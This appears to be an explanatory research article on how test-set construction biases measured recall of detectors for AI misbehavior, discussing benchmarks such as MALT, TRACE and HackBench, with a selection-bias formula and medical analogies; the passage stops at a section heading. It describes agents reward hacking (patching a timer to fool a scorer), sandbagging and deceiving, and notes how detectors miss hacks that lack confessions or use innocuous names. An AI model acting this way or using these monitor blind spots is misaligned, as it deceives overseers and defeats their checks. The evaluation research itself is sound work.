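# How attack difficulty biases the test sets for AI misbehavior detectors

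## How a detector test set is built and where attack difficulty enters

A misbehavior detector is a program that scores an AI system's behavior for signs of wrongdoing. Researchers and companies mostly use these detectors on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision by writing code, calling tools and reading files. Agents can misbehave by gaming the test that scores their work instead of doing the work (reward hacking) or by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). They also sometimes lie to users about what they did, or follow a malicious instruction that an outsider planted in an email or web page (prompt injection).

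Researchers evaluate a detector on a test set, which mixes known bad cases with harmless ones. Nobody has a complete list of the bad cases that occur in real use, so most test sets consist largely of injected cases, which researchers produce on purpose by prompting, editing or attacking an AI system. Natural cases, which arise without anyone asking for them, are scarcer. Both kinds go through several rounds of selection before anyone computes a detection rate, and cases that are hard to carry out, label or catch may be less (or more) likely to get through than easy ones. The detection rate on the test set can then differ from the rate in real use. Researchers disagree about the direction of the difference. Some think test sets make detectors look too strong, some think builders pick hard cases and so make detectors look too weak, and some trust only cases found in real use.

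### What detectors read and what their scores mean

A detector can read an agent's final output, the log of its actions, its written reasoning, or the numerical activity inside the model, called activations. The simplest detector is a second language model with a prompt. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pools reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets, gave six language models an agent's task and transcript and asked each for a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, fit to a model's activations. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' transcripts through an open-weight model, scored the activations at each token the agent had written, and used the highest score for the whole run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026)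 describes a detector by the part of the transcript it receives, when it runs, and the function that turns its input into a suspicion score.

A detector raises an alarm when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that score at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. (Some papers report the miss rate, which is one minus recall.) Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without its false positive rate. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that its staff could cope with a false positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best detectors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging in MALT, its collection of reviewed agent transcripts. Misbehavior is rare in most real traffic, so even a 5% false positive rate can produce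 far more false alarms than catches. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a detector with those reward-hacking figures raises about 57 false alarms for every case it catches.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. The part of the plot where the false positive rate is below 1% has an area of at most 0.01, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

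Some real detectors come close to this. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, and it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. Those rates are per harmless turn, and a run averages 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably well above 1%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an older deception probe with a slightly lower AUROC, 0.963, but a recall of 87% at a 1% false positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), AUROCs on two test sets were 0.957 and 0.935, but recall at a 5% setting was only 64% and 72%, below the study's preset requirement of 80%. Small test sets add another problem, because with fewer than 100 harmless cases, a single false alarm puts the false positive rate above 1%. *Probing and Steering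 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the 1% column blank for such sets.

Pooling several datasets can distort AUROC too. Quan and colleagues point out that a detector can get a higher pooled AUROC by separating the easy bad cases of one dataset from the easy harmless cases of another. Their best detector had a pooled AUROC of 0.962, but its average AUROC was 0.943 when they scored each dataset separately.

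Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids most of this. It also stays the same when bad cases become rarer, which is why Pramod and colleagues prefer it to the F1 score, another common summary. But recall still varies with the mix of bad cases, which depends on how researchers built the test set.

### One case through the pipeline

METR describes a run in which an agent was asked to make a piece of GPU code faster. The agent instead patched the clock so that the scoring script would measure only a thousandth of the actual time. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the language models METR tried as a detector, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". Whether a case like this stays in a dataset depends on the inclusion rules, meaning any steps that determine which cases are kept. A typical pipeline has more of these rules than a reader of the final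 score would guess.

A test set can include only the cases its builders manage to find or produce. To find cases, METR searched its existing runs for anomalous scores and for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", used some automated classification, and then reviewed every hit by hand. A thousandfold speedup stands out in such a search more than a cheat that cuts runtime by a believable 10%. Injected cases require a model that follows the prompt to misbehave. METR made all its prompted sandbagging runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models followed such prompts far less often. Prompting models to reward hack worked poorly. The resulting collection has 1,505 prompted runs of sandbagging-like behavior and 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking.

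Next, the attack succeeds or fails. If the scoring script keeps its own clock, the patch achieves nothing, and a success filter (a rule that keeps only attacks that reached their goal) would drop the run. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts attempts and successes separately. Its 60 runs by a small agent included 14 exploit attempts, 12 of them successful, and 35 honest failures. METR also labels attempts, on the grounds that success often has no clear criterion and that failed sandbagging may appear before competent sandbagging does. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept only successes for sycophancy, the habit of bending an answer toward what a prompt suggests. The model had to answer correctly without a misleading cue and switch to the cued wrong answer when the cue was added. That rule separates influence from plain error, but it also removes every case in which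 the cue failed to work.

Then judges label the case. The clock patch is easy to label because the offending lines are in the code. Much misbehavior is harder to label, so builders often use an agreement filter, which keeps only cases whose label several judges or tools agree on. Yang and colleagues required two experts to agree before they counted a response as gaming its specification. Zhang and colleagues took three votes from a language model on each run and computed deception rates over the runs with a decisive verdict, which made up between 85% and 99% of runs depending on the agent. Other builders count only what a simple rule can recognize. *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of monitoring without labeled examples, counts only edits to test files as reward hacking on one benchmark, because other forms are hard to judge with a rigid rule. Under that definition, 297 of 26,375 actions were positive.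 Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a judge marks a harmless run as bad and the detector correctly does not flag it, the run is counted as a miss. Quan and colleagues warn that a dataset with noisy labels can look difficult for this reason alone.

Some builders also run a reference detector over the candidates and keep the cases it gets wrong, which is called detector-in-the-loop selection. The clock patch, with its score of 0, would be a clear choice. A search that starts from a classifier's alarms tends instead to favor cases that the classifier catches, since reviewers may never see the runs it misses. This bias is related to what medical researchers call verification bias.

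Even a routine exclusion rule can remove hard items disproportionately. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens from their main analysis, which cut the number of test items from 5,174 to 5,021. Their inventory shows that all 153 excluded items came from MALT, which had supplied 286 hacking runs and 286 clean ones. MALT is one of two datasets with long tool-using runs. The four strongest fully tested detectors had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those two datasets than on the rest. Length may not be the reason, since the datasets also differ in source, format and labeling. Still, the length limit removed more than a quarter of the items from one of the harder datasets and none from the easier ones.

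### Two kinds of difficulty

So far, "hard" has meant both execution difficulty, which is how hard an attack is to carry out, and detection difficulty, which is how hard it is to detect. A success filter selects attacks by execution difficulty, while recall depends on detection difficulty, so the filter's effect on recall depends on how the two are related.

Misbehavior that is harder to collect is sometimes also harder to detect. Yang and colleagues describe specification gaming as the hardest of their categories to collect and to detect, because models do it only under particular conditions and the signs are faint. METR similarly notes that its prompted examples of sandbagging are often obvious and that a more capable agent might sandbag more subtly.

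The two can also come apart, and METR's own collection is a good place to see it. Sandbagging was easy to produce on request and reward hacking was not, yet the detectors caught reward hacking more reliably. The reason probably lies in what each leaves behind. A reward hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or output. An agent that sandbags may only need to give up early or make a mistake, and when METR hid the agents' written reasoning from the detectors, performance on sandbagging fell while performance on reward hacking barely changed. (Difficulty in getting a model to cheat on request is an imperfect stand-in for execution difficulty, because a model may decline to do something it could do easily.)

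How hard a case is to detect also depends on the detector. Pramod and colleagues tested detectors on prompt injections and on more elaborate decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. A detector that read the whole conversation and rated the intent behind the tasks had an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but 0.52 on injections, little better than guessing. When the same language model read the same text but rated the agent's current action, its AUROC rose to 0.985 on the same injections and hardly changed on the decomposition attacks.

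A label such as "hard case" needs to specify the detector it applies to. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector in Quan and colleagues' comparison, was more accurate on the two datasets where the strong detectors did worst. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one detector that reads internal activations caught 6% of the lies told by one deliberately trained model (18 of 282) and between 13% and 99% of the lies told by seven others, all at a 2% false positive rate.

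### The direction of the bias

Simple algebra connects selection to measured recall. The target population is the set of attacks that the reported detection rate should describe. For a fixed detector and threshold, the detector flags each attack in this population with probability *d*, and the pipeline keeps it with probability *w*. True recall is E[d], the average of *d* over the target population.

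Out of N attacks, the pipeline keeps about N·E[w]. If keeping and flagging are independent for any given attack, the detector flags about N·E[wd] of those. Measured recall is the ratio, E[wd]/E[w]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so E[wd] = E[w]E[d] + Cov(w,d). Dividing by E[w] gives

**E[wd]/E[w] = E[d] + Cov(w,d)/E[w]**

The last term is the bias. If the pipeline tends to keep attacks that the detector tends to catch, the covariance is positive and measured recall is too high. Measured recall is too low if the pipeline favors attacks that the detector tends to miss. Execution difficulty is not in the formula, so it matters only to the extent that it changes *w* and correlates with *d*.

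The independence condition fails when researchers screen candidates with the same detector they later test. The formula still holds if *d* then stands for the actual outcome, 1 for a flagged case and 0 for a missed one.

Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks has 600 that are easy to catch, 300 medium and 100 hard, and a detector's recall on these groups is 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30. The detector catches 570 + 210 + 30 = 810 attacks, so its true recall is 0.81. We can then apply two inclusion rules to the set, one that favors easy cases and one that favors hard ones.

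| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 810 | 0.810 |
| Easy-leaning rule keeps | 540 (90%) | 150 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 700 | 621 | 0.887 |
| Hard-leaning rule keeps | 30 (5%) | 90 (30%) | 70 (70%) | 190 | 112.5 | 0.592 |

The detector is the same in every row. For the easy-leaning rule, the covariance is 0.621 − 0.700 × 0.81 = 0.054, and dividing by 0.700 gives a bias of +0.077. For the hard-leaning rule, the covariance is smaller in size, −0.041, but the rule keeps only 19% of the attacks, and dividing by 0.19 gives a bias of −0.218. The same covariance therefore produces a larger bias when the filter is stricter. Strictness alone does not cause bias, since a rule that kept a random 19% of attacks would give a smaller and noisier test set with the right expected recall. There is also no bias when a detector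 catches easy and hard attacks equally often, because *d* then does not vary with difficulty.

Selection can therefore change which of two detectors looks better. A rival detector that catches 80% of attacks at every level of difficulty would score 0.80 on any selection of these attacks. Overall, it is slightly worse than the detector in the table, which scores 0.81. It looks clearly worse under the easy-leaning rule but far better under the hard-leaning rule.

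Real pipelines apply several rules in sequence. If the steps act independently within a group, the overall *w* is the product of the chances of passing each step. Applying both rules in the example leaves 27 easy, 45 medium and 7 hard attacks, and gives a measured recall of 0.75. The opposite biases cancel only partly here, and the measured recall alone doesn't show how much error remains. Correcting that error requires estimates of *w* and *d* for each group, and a later section discusses whether they can be obtained.

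The choice of harmless cases also affects measured recall, because it affects the threshold. If the harmless cases are too easy to tell from attacks, a lower threshold meets the same false positive rate on the test set, and measured recall goes up. Hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble attacks, push the threshold back up. Pramod and colleagues made some by taking harmful runs and having the agent refuse in place of its first harmful action. With most of the language models they tried, the detectors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals, although the allowed false positive rate was 10%.

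### The spectrum effect in medicine

The sensitivity of a medical test, called recall in machine learning, depends on the test, the disease and the group of people tested, though doctors long treated it as fixed for a given test and disease. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) show this with rheumatoid arthritis in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*. If 80% of patients carry a blood marker called rheumatoid factor, and a test finds the marker without error, the test's sensitivity is 80%. But in juvenile arthritis the marker is more common among patients who fell ill at a later age, so the same test has a lower sensitivity in those who fell ill younger. A sensitivity measured on a sample is only an estimate of the value in the group that matters.

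This dependence is called the spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) traces the first report of it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Elie and Coste's own data come from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear. Among women with disease, the smear detected 70% of those who came for routine screening and 93% of those whom doctors had referred because of an earlier abnormal result. The referral group contained 285 of the 355 women with disease, so the pooled sensitivity is about 88%, which is much too high an estimate for a screening program. Part of the gap between the groups arose because the people reading the smears knew the patients' histories. Blind readings narrowed the gap to 75% against 89%.

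The effect is strongest when researchers collect the sick and the healthy separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the healthiest of the healthy, which lowers the false positive rate. They cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies in which this design overstated test performance threefold, compared with studies that drew everyone from one population. A detector test set has the same design if it combines prompted sabotage with runs that reviewers have confirmed as benign.

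In these medical examples, severity varies along with age, history and place of treatment. *Identifying Types of Drug Intoxication* (Bigelow, Bickel and Roache, 1985) reports an experiment that isolated severity. Each of 80 healthy young men received one of eight treatments: a low or high dose of amphetamine, diazepam or marijuana, a single dose of the barbiturate secobarbital, or a placebo. Four drug-recognition specialists from the Los Angeles police, who did not know who had taken what, each examined every volunteer for up to 20 minutes, giving 40 ratings per treatment. For each drug given at two doses, the officers detected intoxication more often at the higher dose. Detection rates ranged from 12.5% for low-dose amphetamine to 95% for secobarbital, and the officers judged volunteers on placebo intoxicated in only 2 of 40 ratings. Across all the active treatments, they judged the volunteer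 intoxicated in 155 of 280 ratings, or 55%. That average reflects the doses the researchers chose as much as the officers' skill, because the same officers using the same examination would have had a different average with different doses.

Bigelow and colleagues caution that they knew who had received a drug but not whether a low dose had impaired anyone, so some apparent misses may have been correct judgments. The same caution applies to weak attacks.

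Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, describes the same problem in a 1986 field study. Officers without the specialist training had already arrested each driver, and researchers included only those whose impairment was apparent on a brief first look, before the examination being tested began. Of the 173 drivers included, 94% had drugs in their blood. The specialists judged all 173 to be on drugs, so they were right 94% of the time. Kane notes that a coin toss would have done as well on this sample, in the sense that 94% of its "yes" answers would have been correct.

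In medicine, a severe disease is usually both more harmful and easier to diagnose, so a sample of severe cases predictably makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. With AI systems, however, the most harmful attacks may be the hardest to catch, since an agent that sabotages its work skillfully can do more damage than a clumsy one and leave less evidence for a detector to find. A test set full of severe attacks could therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, so the sign of Cov(w,d) has to be determined from evidence about the particular inclusion rules and detectors.

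## The case that test sets make detectors look too good

A detector may catch 95% of the attacks in a test set because the detector is good or because the attacks are poor, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers who distrust high scores suspect poor attacks because of how test set builders obtain them.

Builders of test sets need many examples of misbehavior, so they tend to collect the ones that are easiest to get. They prompt a model to misbehave or search old runs for bad behavior. A model that misbehaves on request often says so in its reasoning, and searches turn up runs with conspicuous words or implausible scores. These traces make a case more likely to enter the test set and also more likely to be flagged by the detector, so measured recall is too high. Careful attacks that leave no such traces are hard to produce and hard to find, so they rarely enter the test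 set, where missing them would lower the detector's measured recall.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the related concern that the test cases may be the wrong kind of attack. The detectors it discusses are meant to catch AI systems that strategically try to deceive their users and developers, because such systems might also work against other safeguards. It is often unclear whether existing test examples contain strategic deception, since a model that lies because a prompt told it to is following instructions.

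### Prompted sabotage in MALT

METR built MALT because it had begun using language models as detectors in its own evaluations and had no labeled cases to check them against. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, covering 403 tasks and 21 models. Employees and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand and found 1,014 benign runs and 1,676 with some behavior of interest. The other 8,229 are labeled as presumably benign. METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong and left the runs out of its detector results.

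The 103 natural examples of reward hacking come from 98 runs, because five runs carry two labels. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all 1,505 prompted runs, of which 445 show sabotage, 419 show refusals, and the rest show partial solutions, imitation of a weaker model, or reasoning about whether to underperform. METR also searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging and found none, although it had 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left.

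The prompts told Claude to make sure nothing in its code or output revealed the sabotage. But in its reasoning, Claude often wrote that the user had told it to sabotage the task, which no real saboteur would write. METR therefore had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit the reasoning to remove every mention of the instruction. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Sonnet 4 also edited the reasoning from all the normal runs, so that traces of editing would not reveal which runs were bad. Spot checks of a hundred runs found no incorrect edits.

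The edit removes the instruction but keeps the confession, "I want to sabotage this task," which leaves a detector very little to infer.

The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, but METR warns that accuracy on MALT may overestimate true performance. It says the prompted examples are often obvious and that it put only basic effort into getting models to hide what they were doing. It considers strong results on the dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

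It also suggests that some sandbagging leaves no evidence in a transcript, since a capable model that imitates a weaker one may simply look weak. A detector flags a case without evidence about as often as it flags a harmless run, so at a 5% false positive rate it catches about 5% of such cases. At that same rate, the best sandbagging detector caught 78% of the sandbagging in MALT. If half of all real sandbagging left no evidence, and the detector still caught 78% of the other half, its recall in use would be 0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 42%. Nobody knows what share of real sandbagging leaves no evidence.

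One test in MALT measures how well detectors handle reasoning that is hard to read, but not reasoning that conceals its purpose. METR had a language model rewrite the agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, multilingual or full of irrelevant asides, and detector performance hardly changed. But the rewrites were supposed to preserve the content, and the prompt for the vague version explicitly required the model to keep any discussion of sabotage.

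The benign runs may also make detectors look too good. For the main results, METR compared each misbehavior only with benign runs and left out runs with other kinds of bad behavior. Detectors did worse when those runs were included, especially on reward hacking, because they tended to flag any odd behavior, not just the kind they were looking for. The runs also came from different models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs, while an older Claude model produced all the prompted sandbagging. A classifier trained on these transcripts could do well by learning to tell the models apart. The risk is smaller for METR's own detectors, which were prompted language models that weren't trained on the data.

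The two scores are hard to reconcile with the view that injected cases make detectors look too good. The higher score, 0.96, comes from natural cases, which no prompt could have made obvious, and the lower score comes from prompted cases. This comparison doesn't show that prompting makes cases harder to catch, because reward hacking and sandbagging are different behaviors. But if the 0.96 is too high, the cause must be either how the natural cases were found or the harmless runs they were compared with.

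### Searching for cases that name themselves

The keywords in METR's search for reward hacking included "hack", "patch" and "fast path". Two agents might both tamper with a timer, but one writes a comment about hacking the clock, while the other calls its function `calibrate_timer` and explains nothing. The keyword search finds only the first run. The second enters the dataset only if its score is strange enough or a classifier flags it. A language model reading the transcripts would probably also find the first run easier to detect. The manual review that followed could remove false hits but could not recover runs that METR's search had never returned.

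*Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flaws in their tasks, gives some idea of how much an agent's own words help a detector. GPT-5.4 scored each exploit in three versions: the original, a "sanitized" version whose reasoning no longer mentioned hacking, and a stripped version with only tool calls and their results. Recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 82% on the original versions to 44% on the stripped ones, while AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

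Stripping also removes the agent's ordinary explanations of what it was trying to do, so missing confessions don't account for all of that loss. The sanitized version is a cleaner test of their effect, and it changed AUROC only slightly. AUROC fell most for the exploits that looked most like legitimate work, where the largest drops were 0.04 and 0.03. In this collection, explicit admissions seem to account for a modest part of detectability, and the rest of the commentary seems to account for more.

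MALT offers some evidence against a strong keyword effect. Hiding the agents' reasoning made little difference to reward-hacking detection, though only 45 of the 98 hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. Detectors also miss some hacks that the run openly describes. The clock patch that o4-mini praised as valid optimization had a code comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that its detectors had not flagged. The keyword search and the detectors clearly overlap only in part, and nobody has measured how much of the 0.96 the overlap explains. A simple first step would be to score the keyword list itself as a detector on the same runs.

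### AutoMonitor-Bench and the clear-pair rule

Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench from 1,505 pairs of responses (3,010 samples). Each pair has one bad and one benign response to the same request. The pairs cover violations of safety rules or permissions (1,172 samples), sycophancy and bias (962), and specification gaming (876), in which a model satisfies a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task.

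Pairing two responses to the same request prevents a detector from scoring well by learning that some topics are suspicious. But a case stays in the benchmark only if it has a clear benign partner, which excludes many cases. For sycophancy, the builders gave the generating model up to five attempts to produce both responses and skipped the question if it failed. For specification gaming, they added cues to the prompts, such as a promised bonus or a note that the system relies on the model's own report of whether tests passed, and kept only requests where the good and bad responses contrasted clearly.

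Their reason is that a poor answer that occurs naturally could be gaming or incompetence, and often nobody can tell which. They describe the result as favoring "verifiability over distributional naturalness". But a skilled cheat would try to make its work pass for an honest mistake, and the rule tends to leave out such work. The two-expert agreement filter on the same category may have a similar effect. Detectors would likely do worse on the excluded cases, but this is unproven because nobody has scored detectors on them.

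The benchmark hardly makes detectors look good in any case. Across 22 language models, miss rates ran from under 10% to roughly 70%. Here are four of them, each asked for a simple yes or no, with the miss rate first and the share of benign partners wrongly flagged second:

| Detector | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
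| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

The builders consider specification gaming the hardest category to detect, and it is harder than sycophancy for all four models, even though their miss rates on it are lower. The models flag about half or more of the benign partners in this category, so many of their catches come from a general tendency to flag this kind of response. The gap between recall and the false alarm rate is 15 to 32 percentage points for specification gaming, compared with 37 to 58 points for sycophancy.

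A training experiment provides better evidence that easy cases make detectors look too good. Yang and colleagues assembled 153,581 examples of known, relatively easy-to-construct misbehavior and used them to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a detector. Training only on insecure code cut its miss rate on new insecure-code cases from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. A builder who tested only on such cases would have reported a nearly perfect detector. But the same model missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before any training. Training on the whole collection gave a miss rate of 70%.

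The larger Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern, and its false alarm rates show that training made it much less willing to flag anything in this category, rather than destroying an ability it once had. Before training, it flagged 57% of the gaming responses in code and 47% of their benign partners, so it could barely tell them apart. After training on insecure code, it flagged 10% and 1%. The gap stayed at around ten points, so the model had learned next to nothing about gaming.

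Insecure code and specification gaming differ in kind as well as in subtlety, so the experiment can't show whether the test was too easy or unrepresentative. Either problem would mislead someone relying on the reported score.

### Synthetic sets can be hard

The argument is weakest where it assumes that test cases that take little effort to produce must be easy. A builder who can ask a language model for cases can also ask it for difficult ones.

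In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) present TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, which average about 26 messages. The prompt required that the hack emerge gradually from the work, that the user not ask for it, and that a reader have to follow several turns to see it. The benign sessions were hard negatives, written so that recognizing them as harmless would take some thought. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%.

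The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of hacks caught, but they define Detection Rate as macro F1, which averages a score for hacks with a score for benign sessions and counts both false alarms and misses. On a balanced set, random guessing would score about 50%. A detector that rarely raises a false alarm but misses most of the hacks can therefore score 45%. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it flagged very few, and all of those were hacks.

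The errors suggest that candid cases are not always easy. When the user accepted a hacked solution, detectors often treated that as proof that nothing was wrong. They also tended to clear an agent that was open about its shortcut, for example by admitting that its code was inefficient. Detectors may have missed the clock patch for a similar reason, since its comment described the tampering as a performance trick.

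Models' descriptions of a hack also usually matched its true type when the agent had altered tests or targeted particular test cases, but matched much less often when it had padded its code for style or exploited leaked information. This comparison covers only hacks the models had already flagged, so it measures how accurately they described hacks more than how many they caught. Still, a test set that counts only edits to test files as hacks, like the one the Hodoscope study used for one benchmark, probably covers the part of reward hacking that detectors describe most accurately.

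TRACE is still not easy for newer detectors. Quan and colleagues' strongest detectors lost a lot of recall on two datasets, TRACE and MALT, where their AUROCs were 0.79 to 0.90.

Even TRACE limits how hard its hacks are to detect. The prompt required each hack to be "detectable through careful analysis", and automated checks screened the sessions for detectability before any engineer saw them. The engineers rejected more sessions in subjective categories, such as needlessly complex code. They rated the difficulty of the final set at 2.5 out of 5 on average, which means a typical case takes between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour to review. Hacks at the top of the scale, which take an expert an hour to find, must be rare.

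Detectors may also respond to the style of the model that wrote the synthetic cases. Pramod and colleagues generated most of their misuse benchmark with one model, Gemma 4. To try to rule this problem out, they repeated their core tests with eight other models as detectors and checked whether effects that other researchers had found also appeared in their data. Checks like these can show that a result doesn't depend on one generator, but not that the attacks are as hard to catch as real ones.

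*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the problem by hiding synthetic hacks inside real work. The researchers took long transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, had a model insert commands that carried out a hack, and then changed only the later outputs that the hack would have affected. The resulting benchmark, HackBench, has 128 such transcripts and 41 with natural hacks. The median transcript is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, one of which is a hack. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. This score can't be compared with recall on MALT, because the detector had to name the exact commands, which is harder than flagging the run.

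Li and colleagues turned to injection because natural hacks were scarce and too similar. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and when they did, it was in only a few ways, such as making up results or choosing favorable random seeds. To find natural hacks, Li and colleagues first screened transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the setup that had the highest recall in a pilot. Any natural hack that this detector missed was therefore left out of the benchmark, while injected hacks did not have to pass the screen because the builders already knew where they were.

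## The case that selecting hard cases makes detectors look too weak

HackBench kept the natural hacks that a detector had caught. Other test-set builders keep the cases a detector missed, because reviewing obvious cases seems a poor use of time. Critics of this practice argue that the resulting score mostly reflects how the builders chose the cases.

The hypothetical detector from the first section, which caught 810 of 1,000 attacks, shows how large the effect can be. It missed 190 attacks: 30 easy, 90 medium and 70 hard. If a builder makes a test set from only those 190, the detector's recall on it is zero. A second detector with the same recall at each difficulty level, but otherwise independent mistakes, catches 59% of them. The rival that catches 80% at every level still catches 80%, although it is slightly worse than the other two on the full set of 1,000.

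Ordinary attackers don't send only the attacks that one particular detector misses, so these scores describe no real population of attackers. (An attacker who can test attacks against the detector in advance comes closest, and a later section discusses such attackers.)

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make this argument about language tests. They call collecting a model's failures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the model used for selection, or just different ones, because the test has no items that would expose the new errors. Selection can also leave the test with no items for skills the older model had mastered. For example, if a detector reliably catches crude sabotage, a test built from its misses contains no crude sabotage, and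 a replacement that misses all of it would lose no points.

### Filtering with AFLite

Most of the evidence on detector-in-the-loop selection comes from language tests, whose builders either filter existing items or have people write new ones. The best-studied filter is AFLite. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyzed it in detail. AFLite is meant to remove items that a model can answer through a shortcut. For example, in SNLI, a widely used dataset, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model RoBERTa gets 72% of the answers right from the second sentence alone, compared with about 33% for guessing.

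AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside.
2. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Split these items at random, fit a simple linear classifier to one part, and let it predict the labels of the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Score each item by the share of its predictions that were correct.
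5. Drop the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold such as 75%. Go back to step 3 with the remaining items, and stop when few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Filtering SNLI reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset of the same size still gave 88.3%, so the smaller amount of training data explains little of the drop. Le Bras and colleagues consider the lower figure more accurate because shortcuts had inflated the higher one. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and they concede that the filter may remove items that are easy even without shortcuts.

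That concession matters for misbehavior detectors. When an agent writes "I want to sabotage this task", the confession is a misleading shortcut if real saboteurs never write such things, but a legitimately easy case if some do. AFLite would tend to remove the example either way, because it filters only by how predictable the label is.

### Writing items until a model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called ANLI by paying people to fool a model. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to match. If the model labeled the sentence correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the model's apparent mistakes, and only confirmed mistakes could enter the test set.

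The first round's model, BERT-Large, scored 0% on the resulting test set "by design", but only 18% of the examples written in that round were confirmed model mistakes. That share fell to between 8% and 9% in the next two rounds, which used stronger models. The full record of attempts shows how often paid writers fool a given model. The test set leaves out the failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate that rate.

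Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used a similar procedure to build AdversarialQA, a set of questions about short passages. They ran it separately against three models of increasing strength, which the question writers beat 59%, 47% and 44% of the time. No model got any of the questions collected against it exactly right. When they retrained each model on its original training data with new random seeds, the copies got 11%, 20% and 16% of those questions right.

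Some of the difficulty therefore came from accidents of a single training run, but most did not, because the original models had answered between 66% and 87% of ordinary questions correctly. The copies evidently shared most of the originals' weaknesses. By contrast, the hypothetical detector with independent mistakes caught 59% of the first detector's misses.

### How the choice of adversary changes scores and rankings

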